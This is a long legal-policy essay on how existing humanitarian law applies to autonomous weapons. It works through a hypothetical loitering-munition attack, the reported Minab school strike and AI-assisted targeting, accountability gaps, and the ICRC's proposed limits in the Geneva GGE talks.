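During the Tuesday debate, Ukraine said that not fully defining control and judgement could be a deliberate strategy, but one that governments should choose "with our eyes open". A list of measures makes this strategy more workable because governments that disagree about the meaning of control can still agree that a weapon should have a time limit, and a lawyer reviewing the weapon can check whether it has one. A heading on time limits can cover both a ship's gun that runs for days at sea and a drone that searches a town for ten minutes.

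However, the old disagreement returned as an argument about whether the measures are compulsory. Governments that opposed a new standard of human control also opposed a mandatory list, for much the same reason. Without thresholds, even a mandatory list would only identify the settings a commander has to consider, and the values would have to come from existing law. For example, eight hours and ten minutes are both limits on how long a munition can operate. To decide whether eight hours is too long, the lawyer has to consult the duties of verification and constant care, and ask what traffic is likely to use the road during that time.

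The loss of the measure on mission parameters weakens the list more than the missing numbers do. Limits on time, area and targets restrain a weapon only if it cannot change them. Without that measure, the list does not expressly prevent software from extending its own search or adding a new kind of target, although a commander who knowingly launched such a weapon would struggle to show that anyone had anticipated its effects.

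## One attack tested against existing legal obligations

To decide whether eight hours is too long for a munition to search, a lawyer can begin with the duties of the people who launch it. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by SIPRI and the ICRC, and Boulanin and colleagues (2021) offer a method of asking, for each duty, who must do what, and when. The 2020 study often uses the phrase "human control" for whatever measures turn out to be necessary, so a reader can follow the method without first agreeing on what control means.

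Both studies address their questions to the "users" of a weapon, meaning everyone who plans, decides on or carries out an attack with it. The 2020 study concluded that users need reasonable certainty about the weapon's effects in the place where they use it. Engineers can contribute to this certainty through testing, but their work during development cannot replace a judgement about the specific attack. The table applies the questions to five duties.

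| Duty | Who must act | When | What they must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify the targets | Those who plan or decide on the attack | Before launch, and perhaps again during the search | What fits the target profile, how often the software is wrong, and which civilian objects are in the area |
| Choose means that minimize civilian harm | The same people | Before launch | How another weapon, area or time limit would change the expected harm |
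| Refrain from a disproportionate attack | The same people | Before launch | The expected civilian harm and the military value of the targets |
| Cancel or suspend an unlawful attack | Anyone in charge who can still stop it | From launch until the attack ends | Whether the situation has changed and whether the weapon can still receive an order |
| Spare people who surrender | Those who decide on or carry out the attack | Until the strike | Whether a sensor or a supervisor would notice a surrender |

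### Five radars and five hundred civilian vehicles

The figures in this hypothetical attack are invented. A commander wants to destroy enemy air-defence radars mounted on lorries so that aircraft can cross an area of 400 square kilometres that night. Intelligence officers believe that five radars are somewhere in the area, along with 500 civilian vehicles. The commander plans to launch twelve munitions that search with cameras and dive at anything their software classifies as a radar. In tests, the software recognized 90% of radars and mistook 0.5% of civilian vehicles for radars.

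The munitions should hit 4.5 radars on average (90% of five) and 2.5 civilian vehicles (0.5% of 500), so about 36% of the strikes would hit civilian vehicles. The share is this high, despite an error rate of one in 200, because there are a hundred civilian vehicles for every radar. A lawyer who read only the test report would miss this, since the share depends on the traffic as well as the weapon.

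Suppose further intelligence places two of the radars in a square five kilometres on each side. If civilian traffic is equally dense everywhere, this square contains about 31 civilian vehicles.

| | Wide search | Narrow search |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 400 sq km | 25 sq km |
| Radars present | 5 | 2 |
| Civilian vehicles present | 500 | about 31 |
| Radars hit, on average | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| Civilian vehicles hit, on average | 2.5 | about 0.16 |
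| Civilian share of strikes | 36% | 8% |
| Chance of hitting at least one civilian vehicle | 92% | 14% |

The last row assumes that the software's mistakes are independent of each other. They may not be, since if one munition misidentifies a particular model of van, the others probably will too.

The civilian share falls because the commander knows where two of the radars are. A square of the same size chosen at random would contain an average of 0.3 radars, and the civilian share would still be 36%. A rule limiting the search area to 25 square kilometres would therefore reduce the number of mistakes, but it would lower the civilian share only if commanders used intelligence to choose the area.

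### Verifying the targets

The commander must do everything feasible to verify that the targets are military objectives. In the wide search, nobody has located any radars, so the commander relies on the software to verify the targets. States disagree about whether the law allows this or requires a person to make the evaluation.

On either view, the commander must take feasible precautions. A reconnaissance flight might locate the other three radars, or the commander could wait until their crews switch them on. The CCW's protocols define feasible precautions as those that are "practicable or practically possible" in the circumstances, including humanitarian and military considerations. If the aircraft are not due until night and a reconnaissance drone is available, launching the wide search in the morning would be hard to justify. If the radars are already guiding missiles at aircraft overhead,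 far fewer precautions are feasible.

The commander could also change the target profile so that the munitions attack a vehicle only if it looks like a radar lorry and is transmitting a military radar signal. They might then recognize only 60% of the radars, because some crews will have switched theirs off, but mistake only 0.05% of civilian vehicles for radars. Across the full 400 square kilometres, they should hit three radars and 0.25 civilian vehicles on average, so about 8% of the strikes would hit civilian vehicles, as in the narrow search. A stricter profile can therefore partly make up for a larger area.

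Radars are relatively suitable targets for this kind of weapon because they are military by nature. Boulanin and colleagues accepted in 2020 that users may sometimes assume that everything matching a profile for warships or incoming missiles is a lawful target. A bridge, however, is a military objective only while its location or use makes it one, and the software cannot determine this from its shape. Some states would instead presume that anything inside a defined area of heavy fighting, sometimes called a "kill box", is a legitimate target. According to the 2021 study, indicators such as location are arguably insufficient by themselves. In the worked attack, the presumption would make all 31 civilian vehicles in the square targets without anyone having looked at them.

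The commander also has to know where the 0.5% came from. If engineers tested the software on motorway traffic, and farmers in this area drive lorries with tall machinery on the back, the true rate might be 2%. In the wide search, the software would then on average classify ten civilian vehicles and 4.5 radars as targets. Twelve munitions could not strike them all, and about 69% of the strikes would hit civilian vehicles. According to the 2020 study, users don't need a deep understanding of how the software works, but they do need to know enough to predict its effects where they use it. The 0.5% figure alone is not enough for that, so someone also has to tell the commander about the test conditions.

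### Weighing the expected harm

Proportionality covers harm to people as well as vehicles. If each civilian vehicle carries two people, and a strike kills everyone inside, the commander should expect five civilian deaths from the wide search and about 0.3 from the narrow one. These figures exclude bystanders near the real radars. The commander must weigh this expected harm against the military advantage of destroying the radars, which depends on the operation. If one surviving radar is enough to keep the aircraft away, destroying four of the five may achieve little.

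No formula determines how many civilian lives may be lost for each radar destroyed. The experts whose views the 2020 study draws on agreed that statistics can support the proportionality assessment but cannot replace the decision a person must make. The calculation can still help a commander identify a bad plan. If the search is extended from the small square to the whole area, the attack hits on average 2.7 more radars and about 2.3 more civilian vehicles. In a separate attack on the remaining 375 square kilometres, about 46% of strikes would hit civilian vehicles. The average for the whole area does not show this because it includes the small square, where the intelligence is good.

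### When the area changes after launch

The figures so far count only the traffic at the moment of launch. Suppose 30 more civilian vehicles drive into the small square every hour, while the two radars stay where they are. If the munitions could keep searching for six hours, they would encounter about 211 civilian vehicles and be expected to hit one of them. The civilian share of strikes would rise to 37%, slightly higher than in the original wide search. With a twenty-minute limit, it would be about 10%. Loitering longer may still be worthwhile if the radars are hard to find, but the commander has to include the extra traffic in the assessment.

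A time limit does not deal with sudden changes. Ten minutes after launch, a surveillance drone shows sixty aid lorries entering the square. They are the same model as the lorries that carry the radars, so the 0.5% figure no longer applies to them. If the software mistakes one in ten for a radar, the munitions could hit six. Attackers must cancel or suspend an attack when it becomes apparent that it will be disproportionate, so a commander with a working link to the munitions must use it to do so.

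If the munitions have no link, the answer is disputed. Boulanin and colleagues reported that some states and experts infer from the duty to cancel that users must supervise an autonomous weapon and remain able to intervene. Others reply that this would cast doubt on the legality of every missile that cannot be recalled after launch, and that the law requires only feasible precautions. The 2020 study came close to the stricter view, concluding that human supervision seems necessary in all but the most static and predictable environments. Even on the more permissive view, the commander should have considered before launch whether convoys use this road and whether a munition with a link was available.

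Supervision also requires more than one person at a screen. Boulanin and colleagues cite a rule from the robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke that requires one person per vehicle, one per payload, and one safety officer. Twelve munitions with one payload each would require 25 people. The rule may be too demanding for munitions that fly for only a few minutes, but it shows how easily a military could overestimate what one operator can do. An enemy may also jam the link, so the commander needs a plan for lost contact, such as having the munitions destroy themselves over open ground.

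### The crew that surrenders

Suppose a radar's crew stop their lorry, get out and stand beside it with their hands up. The law protects the crew, but the radar is still military equipment. Because the munition's profile describes only the lorry, the software may classify the vehicle correctly and the strike may still kill people who have surrendered.

A supervisor who saw this on video would have to try to stop the attack. If nobody was watching, the attack's legality under Article 41 depends on whether the attackers "should" have recognized the surrender in the circumstances. One argument is that they could not have, since no one could see the crew. Another is that the commander created this situation by choosing a weapon that cannot detect a surrender when enemy troops nearby were already giving up. Article 41 has no rule on how far back to look when applying this test, but the second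 argument is stronger if the commander had reports of earlier surrenders.

In 2020 Boulanin and colleagues distinguished weapons that target people from weapons that target objects. For people, they thought closer human involvement was probably always necessary, because a person can become protected at any moment. For objects, a narrow target profile and a controlled area might occasionally provide enough certainty without supervision. A radar with a crew does not fit neatly into either category. The commander could partly address this by limiting the attack to radars that are transmitting, because a crew that has surrendered has probably, though not certainly, turned its radar off.

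### Limits without a definition of control

The commander now has reasons to limit the area, the search time and the target profile, and probably to keep a link to the munitions. Each limit comes from a duty that already binds attackers, and none requires the commander to know how much control is "meaningful". The GGE had reached much the same list in a different way. According to Digital Watch's summary, the group's 2023 report said states should limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations.

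The method also explains why the right limits differ from one attack to another. At a workshop in June 2019, SIPRI and the ICRC had experts work through fictional attacks on land, at sea and in the air, and no single combination of measures suited all of them. If jamming rules out supervision, for example, users need a narrower profile or a shorter search to compensate. Over empty desert, with no civilian vehicles to hit, the munitions could search for hours with little legal difficulty. A treaty that set one maximum search time for every weapon would be too strict in the desert or too loose near the road.

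### Where the duties run out

The calculation can show that the narrow search is better than the wide one, but not that a civilian share of 8% is low enough, because no treaty article sets an error rate. According to Boulanin and colleagues, one question states still had to answer was how much predictability the law demands.

The law does not settle which rate a lawyer should examine. A manufacturer could truthfully report that the software misidentifies 0.5% of civilian vehicles. An opponent could reply, also truthfully, that 36% of the strikes in the wide search would hit civilian vehicles, or that the attack is 92% likely to hit at least one. The duty to minimize harm suggests comparing the munitions with the alternatives. If the only other way to destroy the radars is an artillery barrage that would hit twenty civilian vehicles, the wide search looks much better. But the least harmful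 weapon available can still cause excessive harm, and the law sets no numerical threshold for "excessive".

The rules on proportionality and precautions also apply to an "attack", and lawyers disagree about what counts as one in this case. Additional Protocol I defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary" without saying when one begins or ends. In the 2020 study, Boulanin and colleagues argued that an attack begins when someone activates the weapon, because from then on it directly endangers everything in the area that fits the profile. They cited a 1982 survey of military lawyers, who generally felt that laying a mine becomes an attack whenever the mine directly endangers a person. A rival view is that the attack begins only when the weapon detects or selects a target. The United States told the GGE in 2019 that activating a weapon might not be an attack, and that a single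 firing might be only part of one.

This choice could decide whether the wide search is lawful. If the whole operation is one attack on five radars, the commander makes one judgement at launch and can weigh the 2.5 civilian vehicles, as incidental harm, against the 4.5 radars. If every strike is its own attack, the munition that hits a farmer's lorry has attacked a civilian object, and destroying the lorry brings no military advantage to weigh against the harm. The legal question is then whether anybody did everything feasible to verify that target, which only the software examined. An army that wants to use such munitions therefore has an interest in calling the operation a single attack, as Roff and Moyes feared in 2016.

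Existing law limits this in one situation. Article 51(5)(a) forbids bombarding several clearly separated military objectives in a town or village as if they were a single objective. If the five radars stood in different parts of a town, the commander could not treat the town as one target. The rule does not clearly apply to radars spread across farmland. In 2021 Boulanin and colleagues asked whether the rule means that an autonomous weapon needs new authorization before attacking each distinct target on a mission, or only that the targets must belong to a larger, coherent objective. They found no agreed answer.

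It also matters when an attack ends. If the commander suspends the search while the aid convoy passes and then resumes it, this may still be the same attack, and the original assessment might remain valid. If the commander also sends the munitions a new target profile during the pause, a new attack may have begun, even though the two situations could look exactly the same in the air. A new attack would presumably require a new assessment.

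Lawyers also disagree about how long a judgement remains valid. Suppose the commander counts 31 civilian vehicles in the square at dawn and launches three hours later. Another 30 arrive every hour, so the count could be 90 short if none have left. Most states that have addressed the question say it depends on the environment, and judgements must be made closer in time to the use of force where civilians are present and conditions change quickly. In 2020 the GGE's chair summarized this as a requirement for human judgement to be "reasonably temporally proximate" to the attack. Three hours is probably too long beside a busy road, but it is harder to say whether twenty minutes would be acceptable.

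Some states and experts go further and infer from the duty of constant care that users must keep reassessing while the weapon operates. Opponents say that precautions depend on what is feasible at the time. Boulanin and colleagues noted that this leaves open the critical question of whether "the time" means when the weapon is activated or when it arrives in the target area.

In each of these cases, the rule exists but is unclear. The duties of verification, proportionality and cancellation apply to the munitions, but they do not settle how many mistakes are too many, what counts as one attack, or how long a judgement stays valid. States could resolve some of this by agreeing on an interpretation, for instance that a commander must assess separate search areas separately. Good intelligence about the small square could not then be used to justify the rest of the wide search. States are less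 likely to agree on an error rate, because the acceptable rate depends on the target and on the alternatives.

### What the GGE's text would add

The GGE had a chance to clarify part of this in its December 2025 draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025). The draft prohibited autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or can never be used lawfully. That would not rule out the munitions, because they can be used lawfully in an empty desert. The draft also prohibited using an autonomous weapon if, in the circumstances, people cannot anticipate and limit its effects in an attack "as required by IHL", which could cover the wide search.

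By July 2026, the draft report set out the prohibitions in paragraphs 31 to 34, with the one on effects in paragraph 32. Paragraph 39(c) covered predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. The ICRC argued that paragraphs 32 and 39(c) together put the existing bans on indiscriminate weapons and indiscriminate attacks into practice. The draft report also called for tests in realistic and varied environments, which would help show whether the 0.5% error rate holds in farming country.

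The prohibition on effects raises the same difficulty in the worked attack as the duties behind it. The commander can anticipate that the wide search will hit about 2.5 civilian vehicles, but not which ones or where. The commander can also limit the effects by launching fewer munitions, but this does not change the share of strikes that hit civilians. The wide search passes if "anticipated" means having a reliable average, but fails if it means knowing enough about each strike to judge it. With the words "as required by IHL", the draft left this question to humanitarian law, which does not settle it.

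Predictability is also different from accuracy. A munition that hits one in every 200 civilian vehicles, whatever the terrain or weather, is highly predictable. The predictability requirement would still have been useful, because without it the commander has no trustworthy error rate and cannot do the calculation. Stop Killer Robots, the coalition that campaigns for a treaty, said in March 2026 that adequately understanding a system's effects depends on predictability, reliability and traceability. Traceability matters mostly after an attack, when investigators need to find out why a munition struck the farmer's lorry.

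In January 2026 Acheson reported complaints that predictability, reliability and traceability had disappeared from the draft. They were back by July but missing again from the report the group adopted in September, which also left out the prohibition on effects. Presenting the report a week later, the chair said its measures for reducing risk rested on a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of these weapons "in different circumstances can be understood", according to the United Nations transcript.

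That requirement would probably oblige someone to find out how the software performs among farm lorries. But it is weaker than a requirement of predictability, because a commander can understand that a weapon is erratic. The paragraphs that were kept may not add any duties either. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye said that "must" in paragraphs 31, 32 and 34 reflects only existing obligations.

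### Whether the method still needs a definition

An opponent can object that this method only postpones the argument over definitions. Someone still has to decide which weapons to examine, and even Boulanin and colleagues needed a working definition in 2021. The ICRC called the description in paragraph 25 the foundation for all the later provisions. If states narrowed that description, those provisions would cover fewer weapons, however carefully the group had drafted them.

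The objection is correct about new rules but has little force against existing ones. The duties of verification, proportionality and precautions apply to every weapon, so the commander owes them whether or not the munitions count as autonomous. For new rules, Varella reported that many delegations at the GGE's September 2025 session thought a broad working definition was enough, because the prohibitions themselves would limit what was banned. If a definition is too broad, a lawyer may have to examine a ship's gun that turns out to raise few problems on the open sea. That takes some time, but the navy keeps the gun. The delegations' argument is weaker for a rule that bans a whole class of weapons outright, because the ban would include any weapons in that class that could otherwise be used lawfully.

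The existing duties are a useful check on any definition. Suppose the worked attack is changed so that the munitions cannot strike until an operator approves each target, and the operator approves all seven after a glance at the screen. The 2020 study warned that such a system could in effect be an autonomous weapon "masquerading" as a remote-controlled one. The description in paragraph 25 would probably exclude it, because it cannot attack without the operator. If the operator catches none of the software's mistakes, 36% of the strikes still hit civilian vehicles. Article 57 still requires the commander and the operator to do everything feasible to verify the targets, and a glance would probably not be enough.

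## The Minab school strike and the question of who is responsible

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian deaths in war, has named at least 157 of the dead, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. In April Minab's prosecutor put the toll at 156, replacing an earlier figure of 168. Staff had begun sending the children home because of the war, but many parents said they had half an hour or less to collect them. A teacher who survived said the second missile landed less than a minute after the first. That left no realistic chance to stop the attack once it had begun, so any check that could have saved the school had to happen before launch.

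The US military ran the campaign with the Maven Smart System, AI-enabled software from Palantir that combines intelligence and helps staff find and manage targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that, with Maven's help, US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. Maven is a decision-support system, meaning software that proposes or ranks targets while a person formally approves each strike. Nobody has reported that an autonomous weapon hit the school.

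### What investigators and reporters have found

A preliminary US military inquiry concluded that American forces were probably responsible and that the error came from outdated intelligence, according to Just Security. The school building had once belonged to the Revolutionary Guard naval base beside it. Human Rights Watch, citing the New York Times, attributed the target coordinates to officers at Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts, but three sources told CNN that staff had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence for the sake of "expediency". Staff also missed a note identifying the site as a school, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

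AI's role is less clear. O'Connor writes that media reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, over-reliance on AI and warnings that were ignored. In March, however, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who blamed people and said the early speculation about AI was wrong. According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026), Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. These accounts do not entirely contradict each other. Maven may have passed on a bad record that people had created years earlier, and the pace it made possible may have left people less time to notice the error.

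The Pentagon could settle much of this by publishing the findings of its investigation, but it had not done so by 26 November, almost nine months after the strike. It had opened an Army Regulation 15-6 investigation, which Lawfare describes as a fact-finding inquiry that a commander directs. Central Command received the findings in April. An official said the later delay arose because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps, according to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent. Another official said the military had evidence almost immediately that a missile had struck the site of the school (Associated Press, 2026). President Trump said in June that "nobody" attacked the school on purpose. In July, members of Congress called for the findings to be published (Stewart and Ali, 2026).

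In September a UN fact-finding mission of independent experts found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime at Minab. The experts concluded that the school was "the intended point of impact", according to Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). That would mean the missiles had not strayed and the deaths were not a side effect of an attack on the base next door. The mission interviewed 73 people and studied satellite images and video, but the US government did not answer its requests for information. The mission's report is not binding, and a criminal court would require stronger proof than "reasonable grounds".

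The mission's account of the error also differs somewhat from the one in the press. According to AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026), the mission believed that the United States had not adequately verified the intelligence it relied on, which placed a senior Iranian commander at the site. Both accounts could be true, since an analyst who thought the building was still part of the base would more readily believe that a commander was inside.

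### How much an approval is worth

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Officers could have spent longer on each, because planners can prepare targets weeks ahead and many teams can work at once. Twenty teams working around the clock would have had about 29 minutes per target. The actual review times are not public. Steven Feldstein, a former US official whom O'Connor interviewed, called the time operators have to review the intelligence "exceedingly small" and thought this made meaningful human control harder to ensure.

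Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion too readily and overlook evidence against it. It is the usual explanation for why a person's approval may add little, and it may have contributed to the Minab strike. But if CNN's sources are right, staff also made nearly the opposite mistake by not acting on alerts the software displayed. Staff can make both mistakes, trusting an entry because it comes from an official system and dismissing the system's warnings because checking every one would slow the campaign.

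More time would have helped only if somebody had used it to check another source. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons learned from the Minab school strike* cites the lawyer Marko Milanovic as observing that journalists could tell from public sources that the building was a school. Military staff could presumably have done the same. According to targeting experts cited by The Decoder, an automatic comparison with Google Maps might also have flagged the building for a person to examine. Adding software could therefore have improved human control in this case. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features and therefore do not get them.

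Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) raises a different concern, that machine-learning systems infer their answers statistically and will always make some errors. This is true, but it doesn't explain much about Minab as reported, because even a perfectly reliable program would give outdated information if it retrieved a ten-year-old record.

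### Outside the Geneva description but still under the law

The strike falls outside paragraph 25, the description that governments agreed on in Geneva, because Maven cannot attack anything until a person approves. The missiles do not fit the description either, since people had chosen the building before launch. The approval would exclude Maven and the missiles even if a government argued that they were "operating together" as one system, and even if the officer had looked at the file for only two seconds.

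If engineers removed the approval step and let the software choose the buildings and launch the missiles, the same equipment would fit the description in paragraph 25. The old record and the risk to the school would be the same. A treaty covering only weapons that fit that description could therefore encourage a military to keep an approver who does very little.

The duties to verify targets and take precautions have no such limit. They bind the United States as customary law, and they applied to everyone who planned or decided on the strike. Amnesty International argued that relying on outdated intelligence would seriously violate the duty of verification. Human Rights Watch rejected the idea of a "blameless mistake" and said that the military had clearly not taken all feasible precautions, whether or not it meant to hit a school. Feasibility depends on the circumstances, but an argument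 that staff had no time to check the school would be weak, because it was a fixed building and the United States chose when to start the war.

### The same error without an approver

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 for harm caused by learning machines whose behaviour nobody can fully predict or control. Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in 2007. He argued that it would be unfair to blame programmers for behaviour they could not foresee or commanders for behaviour they could not control, and that punishing a machine makes no sense, so nobody can be held responsible.

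To test this on the Minab strike, suppose a commander had instead sent an autonomous munition to search the area for naval buildings, using the same old record. The software classifies the school as naval and the munition destroys it, killing the same people. The error is the same as in the actual strike, except that nobody ever considered that particular building.

Removing the human approver barely changes the state's responsibility, because a state is responsible for its armed forces whether a person or a machine made the final choice. The UN mission urged the United States to pay full reparations, and it could have done the same if the munition had made that choice. However, a state owes reparations only if it broke a rule, and a military that did everything feasible and still made a reasonable mistake may not have broken one. With or without an approver, the central question is why nobody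 had updated the record.

Individual guilt is harder to establish. Rona (2026) points out in *The Iranian School Strike* that not every violation of the law of armed conflict is a war crime. The Rome Statute makes it a crime to intentionally direct an attack at civilians or civilian objects. Lawyers commonly read its general requirement of intent and knowledge to mean that recklessness, or consciously taking an unjustified risk, is not enough for guilt. On this reading, an officer who sincerely believed that the school was a naval building would probably not be guilty.

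Other courts have accepted less than full intent. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Stanislav Galić, the general whose troops besieged Sarajevo, and held that recklessness, but not negligence, could suffice for the crime of attacking civilians. The UN mission reasoned similarly about Minab, finding that the United States was "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" and acted recklessly, which it considered worse than "mere negligence". The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* reaches a similar view by treating gross failures to verify as evidence of a person's state of mind. It argues that failing to take precautions is not itself a war crime, but that the failure here was so obvious that the people involved could hardly deny having accepted the risk.

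That inference is easier to draw about a government than about a person. Suppose one analyst knew that the record was old, another dismissed the alert, and the approving officer saw only an entry marked as a naval building. Together they knew enough to recognize the danger, but perhaps no single person did. A prosecutor would need to find one person who was aware of the risk and went ahead. If CNN's sources are right, that person is more likely to be whoever overrode the warnings than whoever gave the final approval. Völkerrechtsblog similarly objects to the label "human error" because it draws attention to the last decision and away from the people who collected and classified the intelligence.

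Command responsibility lets a court convict commanders who knew, or should have known, that their subordinates were committing crimes and did not prevent or punish those crimes. It requires a subordinate to have committed a crime, so if the analysts and the approving officer were only careless, a commander is not guilty on this basis, however poor the supervision was. A machine cannot commit a crime, so the munition matters here only if its use leaves no guilty subordinate. In either version, a commander who ordered staff to skip the checks could be directly responsible.

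Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Minab revisited* (2026) argues that Article 92 of the US military code, which punishes neglect of duty, is a more realistic basis for individual liability than the Rome Statute. A prosecutor would have to prove only that a person had a duty and culpably neglected it, not that they intended to hit a school. The International Criminal Court would have difficulty acting in any case, because the United States has not joined it and can veto a Security Council referral.

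| Who might be liable | A person approves the strike on the school | A munition selects the school |
|---|---|---|
| The United States | Owes reparation if its forces did not take all feasible precautions | The same |
| The officer who approves or launches | War crime if the officer knew it was a school or, on some views, consciously took that risk; neglect of duty if the officer should have checked | The same tests, applied to what the officer knew about the record, the software and the area |
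| Staff who keep records and handle warnings | Neglect of duty, or a war crime if they consciously took the risk | The same |
| Senior commanders | Liable for their own unlawful orders, and for subordinates' crimes they should have prevented or punished | The same, but the munition does not count as a subordinate |
| Civilian software developers | Possibly, if they knowingly helped to commit a crime | The same, though their choices affect more of the outcome |

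### Whether the gap is peculiar to machines

The munition mainly changes the second row. An officer who approved a strike on this building had an opportunity to look at it, and a court can blame the officer for not using that opportunity. An officer who launches the munition chooses only an area and a kind of target, and can truthfully say they never saw any information about the school. Those who argue that a responsibility gap exists can therefore say that autonomy makes a clear rule unenforceable, because everyone agrees that the law protects a school, yet the person closest to the decision may have been neither reckless nor careless about it.

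Sceptics reply that armed forces rarely punish mistakes that kill civilians, whether or not machines are involved. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. O'Connor, who compares that disaster with the Minab strike, recalls that investigators blamed human error by an overwhelmed crew. In 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon admitted a "tragic mistake" but decided not to discipline anyone. *Mistakes in War* (2024), a legal study of such cases and of the US military's casualty assessments, observes that people usually dismiss such mistakes as sad but inevitable.

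The sceptics are right about most of the problem. A strict intent requirement, a secret investigation and the lack of a court with jurisdiction would obstruct a prosecution over Minab even though people approved the strike. They would obstruct a prosecution over a strike by the munition just as much. An approver with half a minute and no independent information also adds little accountability, and may just be a convenient person to blame.

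Despite this comparison, autonomy still carries risks. If an army replaces a careful approver with software, it removes someone who could have noticed the error and whom a court could have punished for failing to check. Semafor also points out that automation makes more strikes possible, so a mistake in one record or program could recur many times before anyone finds it.

Testing could sometimes make it easier to prove guilt. In the worked example of the attack on the radars, the software's error rate implied a 92% chance that the wide search would hit at least one civilian vehicle. A commander who had read that figure could hardly claim to be unaware of the risk, whereas an officer who trusted an old file might honestly not have known of any. But a commander who never read the test report would have a better defence against a charge of recklessness. A legal duty to read it would help, because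 a military court could then punish the failure to read it. The law could do the same for decision-support systems by requiring a named officer to check the age of a record before approving a strike.

### What the GGE's provisions on accountability add

The GGE adopted two guiding principles on accountability in 2019. One requires people to remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". The other requires states to ensure accountability for these weapons, including by operating them within a responsible chain of human command and control. The principles are not binding, and existing law already prevents a government from escaping responsibility by blaming its software. They are mainly useful for ruling out the excuse that the machine was responsible, which a defendant or a defence ministry might otherwise try.

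The later drafts were somewhat more practical because they also called for a person to assess the legal obligations. This could help a prosecutor prove neglect of duty, since it is easier to show that an officer neglected a check if the army had assigned it to that officer. It would not settle whether recklessness is enough for a war crime, and it could not make a government publish an investigation it preferred to keep secret.

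The removal of traceability from the final text may matter more. At Minab, if the press accounts are correct, investigators could look for an old entry, a note and a series of alerts. With the munition, they would need to recover the sensor readings, the software version and the record it used. The explosion could destroy all of these unless the weapon had transmitted them first. A government that had not required such records could truthfully say that it did not know why the munition selected the school, and no prosecutor could then show that anyone had known of the danger.

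Stronger provisions would still have applied only to the munition, because the GGE's text concerns weapons that fit paragraph 25. The UN mission's recommendation is broader. According to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026), the mission asked all parties to the war to have alleged violations "independently investigated and those responsible held to account". A government can do this without first deciding whether a machine or an officer chose the target.

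## Two rules the ICRC wants added to existing law

In August 2026, shortly before the GGE's last session, the ICRC asked governments to add two provisions to the draft report, but they adopted neither. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people. The other would restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The ICRC thought the draft was already good enough to start treaty negotiations, but it wanted the text to do more than "merely restate the provisions of IHL".

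An ICRC official stressed that month that the organization does not want to ban all autonomous weapons (Al-Monitor, 2026). The ICRC seeks one other ban, on weapons whose effects users cannot foresee, but the July draft already contained a version of that ban.

### What the two provisions say

The ban would cover developing and using any autonomous weapon "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile represents people in some other way. Whether it applies depends on what triggers the weapon, regardless of who dies. The ban would not apply to a munition that dives at a tank, even though it may kill the whole crew, because its target profile describes a tank. A small drone that searches for body heat would be illegal even if it killed only one soldier. The ban would also apply to a drone built to hunt vehicles if its users loaded a profile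 of a person. A profile of a motorcycle with a rider would be harder to classify because it represents both a vehicle and a person.

The phrase about presence, proximity or contact comes from the 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel mines, and the ICRC regards mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons. Whether a pressure mine fits the Geneva description depends on whether a spring can "identify" a soldier. If the mine fits, the ICRC's provision would also ban anti-personnel mines for states that never joined the 1997 treaty, including Russia, the United States, China and India.

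The other provision states that "the use of LAWS is restricted to military objectives by nature". Under Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, an object can qualify as a military objective by its nature, location, purpose or use. Tanks, warships and military radars qualify by nature. A hill may qualify by location, a bridge by purpose if enemy forces are about to cross it, and a hotel by use while troops sleep there. In every case the object must contribute effectively to military action, and destroying it must offer a definite military advantage at the time.

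The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that temporarily carries soldiers. An attacker may lawfully strike it during that time. Suppose someone launches a munition with a profile of that type of bus at nine o'clock. The soldiers get off at half past nine, and the munition finds the bus at ten with commuters on board. The sensor detects no difference, although the bus has become a civilian object again. A tank is much less likely to change its status in this way.

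An army could still attack the bus under the ICRC's rule, but a person would have to choose that particular bus. The rule would not guarantee that a weapon hits only military objects. In the worked example of an attack on five radars, the radars were military by nature, so the wide search would have complied with the rule even though about 36% of its strikes would have hit civilian vehicles. The ICRC therefore wants further restrictions, including confining autonomous weapons to places without civilians.

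### How the limit on targets disappeared

In early 2025, the GGE on LAWS rolling text still restricted autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military objectives by nature, according to a briefing by Article 36. The ICRC finds the same limit in the version of 12 May 2025. By December, the draft referred only to "military objects".

The ICRC cites the December draft as another example of the limit, but the draft's term, "military objects", is not the one used in Article 52 and is ambiguous. If it means objects with a military character, it comes close to the older limit. If it means military objectives of every kind, it adds nothing, because attackers are already barred from striking other objects. Only the second meaning would let a weapon select the bus full of soldiers. Even this wording was gone by July 2026.

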